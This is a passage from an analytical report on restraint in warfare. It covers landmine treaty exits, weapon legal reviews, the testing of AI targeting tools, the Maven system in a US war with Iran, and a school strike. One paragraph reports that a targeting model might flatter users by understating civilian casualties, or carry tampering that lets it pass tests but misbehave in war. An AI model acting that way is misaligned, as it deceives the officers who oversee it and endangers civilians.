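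The war in Ukraine had changed their view of how much the ban might harm them. In *Legality and Reality*, a brief for an Estonian research centre, Delval and Rogers (2026) describe how Russia's defensive line of more than 800 kilometres, with dense minefields, helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. This is better evidence for the value of mines in general than for that of anti-personnel mines, because the ban has never covered anti-vehicle mines. In Finland's case, *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, but also points to political shifts in the United States and Finland and to Finland's population and economy.

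The treaty's exit rules encouraged early departure. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The rule prevents states from leaving just when they most want to use mines, but it also means a government that fears an invasion has to leave before it starts. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave, so in July 2025 it declared the treaty suspended. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension.

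### The limits they promised to keep

The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 (United Nations, 2025), and Poland's on 20 February.

The four ministers who signed the March statement said their countries would still follow international humanitarian law and protect civilians. The Baltic states plan a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders, and Delval and Rogers report that these states would lay anti-personnel mines there only once fighting had begun. Finnish officials say Finland would use mines only in defence, according to UNITED24 Media's *Finland to Reintroduce Anti-Personnel Mines After Ottawa Treaty Withdrawal in 2026*. At the ban's annual meeting, Finland (2025) said it would uphold the treaty's humanitarian principles.

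The five also remain parties to the 1996 protocol, so its technical limits still apply to them and may be demanding in practice. Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026* reports that Finland's first new mines will be simple and cheap, and that it will consider automatic neutralisation only later. Without that feature, the army would have to lay the mines in marked, fenced and guarded areas unless enemy action made this impossible. ReliefWeb found no public discussion in any of the five countries of how their forces would mark and fence mined areas.

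These promises are also harder to check than the ban was. Under the ban, any mine in a field or a warehouse proved a violation, apart from the few that members may keep for training. An outsider who discovers a Finnish mine will have to find out when soldiers laid it, whether they fenced it and what they were defending.

Finland has gone furthest in making its plans public. Its army wants to buy one million mines from Finnish companies and hopes production will start in 2028, Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reported in October. The budget is about 100 million euros, or roughly 100 euros a mine, but the army has signed no contracts for Finnish-made mines. Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines. Perttula's *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (2026) reports that opponents have written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials and foreign ministers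 to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases. Their main argument is the harm mines do elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and Global Rift adds that at least 84 percent were civilians.

The United States loosened its own landmine policy in December 2025. Abramson reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth removed the geographic limits on where American forces may lay mines and left the decision to regional commanders. The new policy covers "non-persistent" mines, which are built to stop working after a set time, so it kept a technical limit while dropping the geographic ones.

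### What made restraint last

| | Submarine rules | Ban on gas | Landmine ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Broke down within weeks | Strong between the main powers | Absent, since Russia never joined |
| Military cost of restraint | Very high | Fairly low | Seemed low until 2022, then high |
| Fit with doctrine | Poor in Germany, better in Britain | Good, because few officers wanted gas | Poor for armies that expect to defend a long land border |
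| Perceived threat | Extreme | Extreme | High, but no war yet |
| Outcome | Nominal | Kept between the main powers in Europe | Dropped by five members |

Perceived threat alone cannot explain the table, because the same governments abandoned one restraint and kept another while fighting the same war for survival. Threat mainly makes a restraint seem more harmful to keep when it already gets in an army's way. Reciprocity also failed differently in the two cases of abandonment. Germany and Britain lost confidence in each other, whereas Finland had no Russian restraint to lose by leaving the landmine ban.

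A norm that fits military doctrine can grow stronger as well as survive. *Most Humane of All Weapons* argues that American air officers between the wars first committed to precision bombing and then justified it as a way to spare civilians. This strengthened the norm of sparing civilians, but the norm came to be more about aiming precisely than about how many civilians died.

### Software that an enemy cannot see

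Reciprocity requires each side to tell whether the other is keeping its word. Suppose that an army gains G by secretly dropping a restraint, and that retaliation would cost it L. The enemy notices a real breach with probability q, but with probability f it also sees a breach where there was none, as Britain did after the *Athenia*. An army that drops the restraint can expect G − qL, and one that keeps it can expect −fL. Keeping it is at least as good when

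(q − f) × L ≥ G.

Suppose G = 4 and L = 10, which are invented values. Gas is easy to recognise, so q might be 0.95 and f 0.05. The left side is then 9, which is more than G, so the restraint holds. Now suppose an army cuts its review of AI-proposed targets from ten minutes to ten seconds. The enemy sees only the strikes, so it can hardly tell whether a mistake followed a long review or a short one. If q is 0.30 and f is 0.25, the left side is 0.5, and the army gains by cutting the review. Harsher retaliation would hardly help, because L would have to reach 80 before the restraint held.

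Reciprocity does little to protect a review inside targeting software. An enemy can use a metal detector to check whether a captured mine meets the 8-gram rule, but it has no similar way to measure a review. Secrecy also makes the restraint easier to abandon. Finland had to give six months' notice and explain its reasons to the United Nations before leaving the mine ban treaty, whereas a commander can shorten a review with an order that no outsider sees.

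Military disadvantage and perceived threat do affect restraints on such software, because a rival's speed, or even the suspicion of it, puts pressure on any review of moving targets. Fit with doctrine is the most promising support for restraint, because it doesn't depend on what the enemy can see. Officers who want to hit the right target have their own reason to check it, but that doesn't give them a reason to spare families living nearby.

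## Testing, legal review and declared principles

An officer who wants to hit the right target needs to know how often the software is wrong. The screen doesn't show that, so testers have to measure it beforehand. Lawyers then have to decide whether the force may use a tool with those errors, and within what limits. Many governments have promised testing and legal review, but far fewer are known to have the staff to do them.

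### Who reviews new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a weapon review. Each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A buyer therefore has the same duty as the developer. Reviewers attach conditions to a weapon if only some uses would be unlawful, and the weapon should never reach the battlefield if every use would be.

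More than 170 states have joined the protocol. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Even if all of them were parties, they would make up less than 12 percent of the protocol's members. Many states keep their reviews secret, so the real number may be higher. The United States and Israel conduct reviews but never joined the protocol, and the United States denies that Article 36 binds states that haven't joined.

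On this evidence, Article 36 is a nominal constraint for most states party to the protocol. Adoption-capacity theory would predict this, because joining a treaty takes little organisational capital, while a review takes lawyers who can follow test results and engineers who can explain them. The protocol also doesn't prescribe a form of review, so a single official or a commander with a legal adviser can conduct one instead of a standing committee.

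### Whether the duty covers targeting software

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, so it could apply to Maven, which is not obviously a weapon because it fires nothing. Lawyers usually define "means" as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan argues that software for finding targets meets this definition even when people make the final decision, but that software for mapping terrain or steering a ship does not.

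American policy is narrower because it requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 Army regulation defined a weapon system as only the parts that directly injure people or damage property, which would exclude software that only recommends targets. But a separate Pentagon directive requires information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute post by two US Army officers. American targeting software may therefore get a legal check under that directive instead of through a weapon review. A state that copied only the American weapon review could miss that check.

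The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that reviewers should consider a targeting sensor together with the missile system it belongs to. That works for a sensor built into one missile. But a tool like Maven can pass targets to many weapons from different makers, so reviewing any one weapon would cover little of what the tool does.

### When an update needs a new review

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognised the tanks. A software update could fix the problem, and troops might need it within hours. The participants asked whether the updated weapon would need a new legal review.

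Under US Army policy, if soldiers substantially change a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office must review the weapon again. Buchan proposes a similar test of "material" change. Software that once guarded a state's own network would need a new review if engineers modified it to attack an enemy's, but a drone would not need one just because it had become lighter. The tyres fall between these examples. The weapon's purpose stays the same, but a model that has learned to accept tyres as part of a tank may also mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a tank.

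Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which avoids the question but creates a lot of work. Suppose a targeting tool contains 12 models and engineers update each one every 90 days, the length of a development cycle at Scarlet Dragon. The reviewers would face

12 × 365 / 90 ≈ 49 updates a year,

or almost one a week for a single tool.

The two officers want the Army to delegate some of the legal review. Unit lawyers could write the first review, or headquarters in a theatre could approve changes to a base system that the central office had already cleared. This would save time, but Buchan doubts that commanders and their lawyers in the field can always reach the technical experts they need. A unit's lawyer also advises the commander who wants the update, which might make the review less independent. The central office could reduce both problems by fixing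 in advance the tests that any new version must pass. The lawyer in the field would then only have to check the results, though the review could be no better than the tests.

### What testers have to measure

Testers first need data from the sensors the force will use, and from places where the weather, terrain and civilian vehicles are like those it will encounter. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a tool meant for another. This is a problem for buyers elsewhere who treat a tool's success in Ukraine as proof that it will work for them.

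They also have to report errors separately for each setting, because an average can hide a high error rate in one of them. Suppose each image shows one launcher, and a detector misses 2 percent of the launchers in 9,900 clear images and 40 percent in 100 snowy ones. Its overall miss rate is (198 + 40) / 10,000, or about 2.4 percent. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the detector often fails in snow.

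Rare errors take many trials to rule out. If a detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake in each setting. Learned models can seldom be mathematically proven reliable, so testers depend on simulations and field trials, which provide only partial evidence. If nobody can explain how a model reached its answers, a good score may also be partly luck. And an enemy can exploit the model's weak points, for instance by changing a school bus's appearance so that software takes it for a military transport.

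Trials have to include operators as well as the detector, because a force relies on both people and software when it decides to attack. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collected advice from 47 lawyers, soldiers, engineers and other specialists on how to preserve human agency. The project defines agency as users' ability to foresee what a system will do, decide in time how to respond, and act in a way that makes a difference. The specialists recommended testing the user interface, identifying a system's known limits before buying it, and reporting users' experience to developers once the system is in use.

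After an update, testers should repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. A version that now recognises tanks with tyres may have become worse at telling a rocket launcher from a farm truck.

### A detector in a new theatre

A detector can become unreliable without any change to its software. Suppose one flags 90 percent of the rocket launchers it sees, and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. Its precision, the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers, is

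precision = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where s is the share of launchers it flags, f the share of other vehicles it flags, and p the share of all vehicles that are launchers. In the old theatre, one vehicle in 20 was a launcher. In the new one, it is one in 1,000.

| | Old theatre | New theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles seen | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Launchers among them | 500 | 10 |
| Launchers flagged | 450 | 9 |
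| Other vehicles flagged | 95 | 100 |
| Precision | 83% | 8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but far fewer alarms come from real launchers. A rare Patriot error was dangerous in 2003 for the same reason, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

Human review helps less than one might hope. Suppose analysts catch 80 percent of false alarms and never reject a real launcher. In the old theatre they approve 450 launchers and 19 other vehicles, so 4 percent of approved targets are wrong. In the new theatre they approve 9 launchers and 20 other vehicles, so 69 percent are wrong. To bring the error rate back to 4 percent, they would have to catch about 99.6 percent of false alarms. Analysts who learned in the old theatre that the detector was usually right might well do worse than before.

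Engineers could also make the detector stricter. If it flagged 70 percent of launchers and 0.05 percent of other vehicles, it would flag 7 of the 10 launchers and 5 other vehicles, for a precision of 58 percent, but it would miss the other 3 launchers. An adopter needs local data to decide sensibly how strict the detector should be, so a supplier's test certificate from another theatre is of limited use.

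### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that people who were not buying or building a weapon would judge whether it worked in realistic conditions. The office approves test plans for major programmes, observes trials, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He described some of the office's functions as redundant, and the Pentagon expected to save about $300 million a year.

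The armed services still run their own trials, and the law still requires an independent report on a major weapon before full production. But half as many people cannot follow the same number of programmes as closely, and AI tools need repeated attention because they change every few months. The staff figures prove a loss of capacity, but not that any particular faulty tool has reached the troops. Where a test was never run, there is no result to help establish whether one has.

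The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 pushed in the same direction. It called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers", as quoted in Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The strategy counted testing and certification requirements among the possible barriers. Allies also have an interest in American testing, because the test office publishes annual reports on American weapons, and a country without its own test ranges can learn from them what the manufacturer may not mention.

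### How the principles were copied

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO agreed on six in October 2021, adding lawfulness. Britain published five in 2022, and in November 2024 its defence ministry issued JSP 936, an internal directive on how staff should put them into practice. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) lists Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among them.

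The wording shows who copied from whom.

| | Testing | Bias | When a system misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Within "explicit, well-defined uses", over the whole life cycle | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | Ability to disengage or deactivate |
| NATO, 2021 | Almost the same, plus NATO or national certification | "Proactive steps" | Same, as one example of a response |
| Britain, 2022 | "Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Covers unintended harm as well | No separate principle, but human control over the whole life cycle |
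| Political Declaration, 2023 | Almost the American text, plus monitoring of systems that keep learning | "Proactive steps" | Same, as one example of a response |

NATO adopted most of the American text. Britain kept the ideas but rewrote them, much as localisation theory would predict. NATO's phrase "proactive steps" later appeared in the American-led declaration, which also says that relevant personnel should be trained to guard against automation bias.

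None of the four texts specifies a maximum error rate, a minimum review time or a required number of trials. Under the declaration, methods and data should be auditable by a state's "relevant defense personnel", so a state can comply without showing anything to outsiders. Human Rights Watch criticises the vague language of "responsibility" in such documents because it may obscure duties states already have under international law. The vagueness also makes decoupling easy.

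### Staff, money and refusals

JSP 936 is the most practical of these documents because it requires each part of British defence to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. These appointments make specific people responsible, but a project that one of them had delayed or stopped would be better evidence that the policy affects practice. When British forces tested a digital targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, the publicity was about reducing the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

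France set up a military AI agency in 2024, plans to spend €2 billion on defence AI by 2030, and has a €50 million contract with Airbus to put AI into military systems. These commitments show that France is serious about AI, but not how much it will spend on checking the systems it buys or builds. Grantland and colleagues see a risk of errors where France has not clearly specified its standards for testing and oversight. A separate budget for test data and independent evaluators would be a good sign in any country, because a government that only wanted a reputation for safety would have little reason to pay for them.

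The best-documented refusals came from the American soldiers who switched off failing algorithms and from Anthropic in its contract dispute with the Pentagon. Neither case shows that a declared principle changed anyone's behaviour. The US Army's rule that a substantial modification voids a weapon's legal opinion is better evidence of a working constraint, because it specifies what triggers a new review and who must conduct it.

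### Fewer signatures

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed its closing document, including the United States and China. About 60 also endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the closing document. The United States and China declined, and Volpi Hiebert also lists Israel and Russia among the states that refused.

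These documents mostly contain modest commitments, such as using AI in line with existing law, so the drop probably does not mean that 50 countries had come to object to the contents. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, attribute it largely to strained relations between the United States and its partners. Governments that are unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign something it might oppose. Horowitz, who proposed adoption-capacity theory, also worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, so he has first-hand knowledge of the process and some stake in it.

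The American refusal fits a wider policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulation. The United States had led the Political Declaration only two years earlier, but American support depended heavily on who was president.

### Pledges on nuclear launch

Declared commitments to human control go furthest for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. An expert commission that advised the REAIM summits recommended in September 2025 that states bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike.

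The 2022 pledge covers systems that inform a decision, such as software that tells a president whether missiles are coming, while the agreement with China mentions only the decision itself. A president who had four minutes to decide and was acting on a false warning from an AI system would therefore still comply with the agreement.

The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, included this narrow pledge on nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it from the revised version that November, when other states began to sign. Like a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, the pledge protects leaders' own authority, so their support for it is little evidence that they would accept limits on conventional targeting. Outsiders also cannot verify that a state is keeping the pledge, because no nuclear state lets rivals inspect its command system.

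### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 1996 protocol limits landmines, is also the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Since 2024 a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later.

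Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian ambassador proposed negotiations that would produce a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October.

Support on that scale did not overcome the consensus rule. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that on the last night, at about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the final wording is public. The experts now have two years to elaborate an instrument,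 and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

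A treaty would not necessarily have covered targeting software. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target, and a decision-support system leaves engagement to people. States discussed military AI more broadly at informal UN meetings in June 2026. Human Rights Watch used them to call for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, but the meetings had no power to adopt one.

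### What nine publics accept

Voters could give governments a reason to keep their promises. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

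Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the software took over more of the decision. The fully autonomous system had the least support in all nine countries. Across the six uses together, the best predictor of support was whether people thought AI would benefit society, followed by hawkish views on military force. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system.

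Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a dangerous necessity. Europeans who distrusted Russia also tended to be more supportive.

The survey has only one question for each combination of lethality and automation, so details of a scenario may have affected the answers. It also leaves out Israel, Russia, Turkey and Ukraine, whose armed forces have recent experience with such weapons. Still, the result suggests that public pressure will focus mostly on weapons that attack by themselves. Respondents who accept AI-selected targets with a person in charge were not asked how long that person should spend reviewing a target. A government can shorten that review while keeping a person in charge, without crossing the line its voters care about most.

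### What a weak declaration can do

Defenders of these declarations don't claim that signing one changes how an army behaves. Horowitz and Kahn see the summits as a bridge between diplomats, who want restrictions, and armed forces, which want to use AI safely and effectively. They propose that middle powers carry on without the United States and China, and take over the practical help to other countries that used to be organised under the Political Declaration. That help would address the main shortage, because a state with no weapon reviewers needs training, sample procedures and access to engineers. It can get these from a country like Australia, which has published its own guide to legal reviews.

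A declaration also gives people inside a ministry something to cite. A test engineer who wants three more months can point out that the minister has endorsed rigorous testing over a system's whole life. This works only if the engineer has some standing and the minister would be embarrassed to refuse. Colombia's army was embarrassed over its kill targets in 2019, but a ministry that keeps its tests secret runs less risk of embarrassment.

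Weak texts sometimes lead to stronger ones. Buchan traces the duty to review weapons back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of mostly European states renounced small exploding bullets. More than a century later, Article 36 extended the duty to any new weapon. But this history also weakens the case for optimism, because nearly half a century after states agreed to Article 36, most of the states bound by it are still not known to carry it out.

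## Human control and targeting restraint in US practice

An ally that adopts American targeting software can copy only the safeguards that American forces still have. Several of these weakened in 2025 and 2026, just as Maven became a central tool in a war with Iran.

### A directive about weapons

The main American rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its best-known sentence requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. American diplomats have relied on it in UN talks, and CNAS (2023) pointed out that the revision left it unchanged.

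The directive also sets more concrete requirements. According to the Department of Defense, a weapon must first perform well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

The directive does not cover Maven because the Department of Defense exempted "systems that are not weapon systems", and Maven does not fire anything. It does cover the same work when a weapon's own software does it, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them. The directive therefore applies to a Patriot battery's computer but not to a program that ranks targets for a whole theatre of war.

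Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the exemption wrongly assumes that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. By the time an officer approves a strike, the software has influenced which targets the officer sees and in what order. They also describe faults that a reviewer might never notice. A model that has learned to please its users could understate expected civilian casualties when an accurate figure would get in the way of the mission. Someone who tampered with a model's training could make it behave well in tests but badly in war. Researchers have seen such faults in experiments, which is weaker evidence than finding them in a targeting tool.

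The exemption has a practical defence, because senior officials could not approve every program that informs a commander. But the Pentagon could require their approval for software that names or ranks targets and still exempt programs such as weather forecasts and fuel tables, which also influence strikes.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive permits foreign sales and transfers of autonomous weapons, even though the United States no longer has exclusive control over them once they leave the country. The directive gives orders to American officials, so a buyer that wants the same standard has to write its own.

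### The civilian-harm plan

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a militant. A year later Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Under the plan, the Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons from past strikes, and assigned specialists to commands to advise on civilian harm before attacks and investigate it afterwards. Planners were to watch for confirmation bias, which was one of the mistakes in Kabul. The plan also covered work with allies and partners, so its drafters meant it to spread to them.

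Congress created a Pentagon office by law to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, The Public's Radio notes. Amnesty International USA says that President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth "slashed" the Pentagon's civilian-harm programmes in 2025. "Slashed" is an advocacy group's word, and the number of commands that still have a civilian-harm specialist present when officers choose targets would be a better measure of what remains.

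A defence secretary cannot repeal a law, but he can reassign the people who carry it out. If an office still exists in law but has too few staff to do its work, the constraint is nominal. A foreign ministry might also copy the 2022 plan from the published text and wrongly believe that it had copied current American practice.

### "Hard-nosed realism"

Hegseth stated the change in approach bluntly in the Pentagon's AI strategy, which he issued on 9 January 2026. The strategy's passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In that passage, Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's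 name for the Pentagon since September 2025.

This clause removes the supplier's own limits but leaves the law in place. The remaining restraint depends on the law and the Pentagon's internal orders. These require less for targeting software than for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to targeting software and American policy on legal reviews focuses on weapons.

At the same time, Maven's place in the military became more secure. On 9 March, ten days into the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, meaning one that is formally approved and in the Pentagon's budget. According to CSIS, he aimed to establish "AI-enabled decisionmaking as the cornerstone" of the plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

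### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it, according to CSIS. The Arms Control Association reports that senior officials said Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons.

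The Decoder gives a slightly different account, in which the language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Suggested targets may not match those struck, because a force can reject a target its software suggested or strike one the software only displayed. Neither figure shows how many suggestions officers rejected.

Officials have consistently said that people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that people approved the strikes, according to Particle News. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That is possible, but it depends on how much time people had for each target.

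The following calculation is only an illustration. It borrows the 20-person cell from the Scarlet Dragon exercises and assumes that each person works one 12-hour shift and does nothing except review targets:

20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 person-minutes per target.

Those minutes have to cover everything, including confirming what the building is, estimating civilian harm, taking legal advice and approving the strike. If two people examine each target together, they have 7.2 minutes for it.

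The real figure could be far higher or lower, because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed targets that day or how much work they had done beforehand. Armed forces prepare files on fixed targets such as naval bases years in advance. If 900 of the 1,000 targets had finished files, the cell could spend all its time on the other 100, with 144 person-minutes for each. But it would then have no time to check whether anything had changed at the 900.

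Striking faster also leads to more mistakes, even when the error rate stays the same. If one target in 500 is wrong, a force that strikes 100 targets a day makes a mistake about every five days, while one that strikes 1,000 makes about two a day.

Reviewers have to consider more than whether a strike is lawful. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a town against troops who depend on its residents for information. Summers doubts that Western forces can keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and wants governments to decide, before they finish integrating the software, which judgements stay with people.

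### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The Public's Radio reported at least 165 deaths and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175, most of them children. No other reported strike of the war killed as many people.

The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security explains that those buildings were a lawful target. President Trump disputed that the United States was responsible, but two American officials told The Intercept that a preliminary military inquiry had found by 11 March that it was.

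Accounts of what caused the attack on the school mostly agree. *The Washington Post*, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the cause was probably an intelligence error in the target list. Particle News cites a CNN report that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still labelled the building a military site, though it had been a school since at least 2016. The agency also checks entries on the no-strike list. According to Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026) ("Pentagon investigation into the attack on a school in Minab, Iran"), Bloomberg reported in September that an internal Pentagon investigation blamed a series of failures, including the old classification.

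The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an American analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the strike. The strike's planners missed the note, and investigators found that the systems involved did not exchange data. Iran's air-defence network had a similar problem in 2020, when a crew shot down Flight 752 after the military had cleared it for take-off.

The published American method for estimating civilian harm requires recent images of the area, which should have given planners another chance to recognize the school in Minab. Either they had such images and misread a working school, or they lacked them and skipped a step or worked under looser rules. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, believes nobody checked whether the building was still a military target or whether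 civilians were inside.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, though it does not treat every honest mistake as a crime. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. The analyst's note strengthens that argument because it means the United States already had the correct information.

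The Pentagon was slow to account for the strike. American officials knew within hours that US forces were responsible, according to *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from PressTV. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet, but AP also found that the military had evidence almost immediately. More than 120 days later, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, AP reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The military had also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to CNN reporting in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

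### What part AI played

According to Military Times, former military officials told the news site Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. A Ukrainian drone maker told Military Times much the same, though he had no inside knowledge. The reported database error supports this view, since the wrong label was years old and a person had either added it or failed to remove it.

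Even if the data was at fault, it is unclear what the software did with it. Maven may have shown the building as one military site among thousands, ranked it highly, or played no part in its selection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that he does not know whether or how Claude helped to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA. Maven's logs for that target would settle the matter, because they would show who opened its file, what they saw and how long they spent on it.

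The strike is an argument for better software as well as for less haste. Planners might have spared the school if Maven's map had shown the analyst's note beside the building. Human approval also added no independent check if officers relied on the same label as the software. Similarly, a second look at the screen would not have helped the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado.

Witnesses made a similar point in Congress on 16 September, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They testified before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members that cannot pass legislation. The five witnesses came from Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, according to the commission's *Artificial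 Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold Maven's logs.

### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also restrain a military through its terms of use. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

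Anthropic could enforce either limit only through the contract. The California court found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the scoring program could not block anything. The limits were therefore much closer to a condition in an arms sale than to a coded lock.

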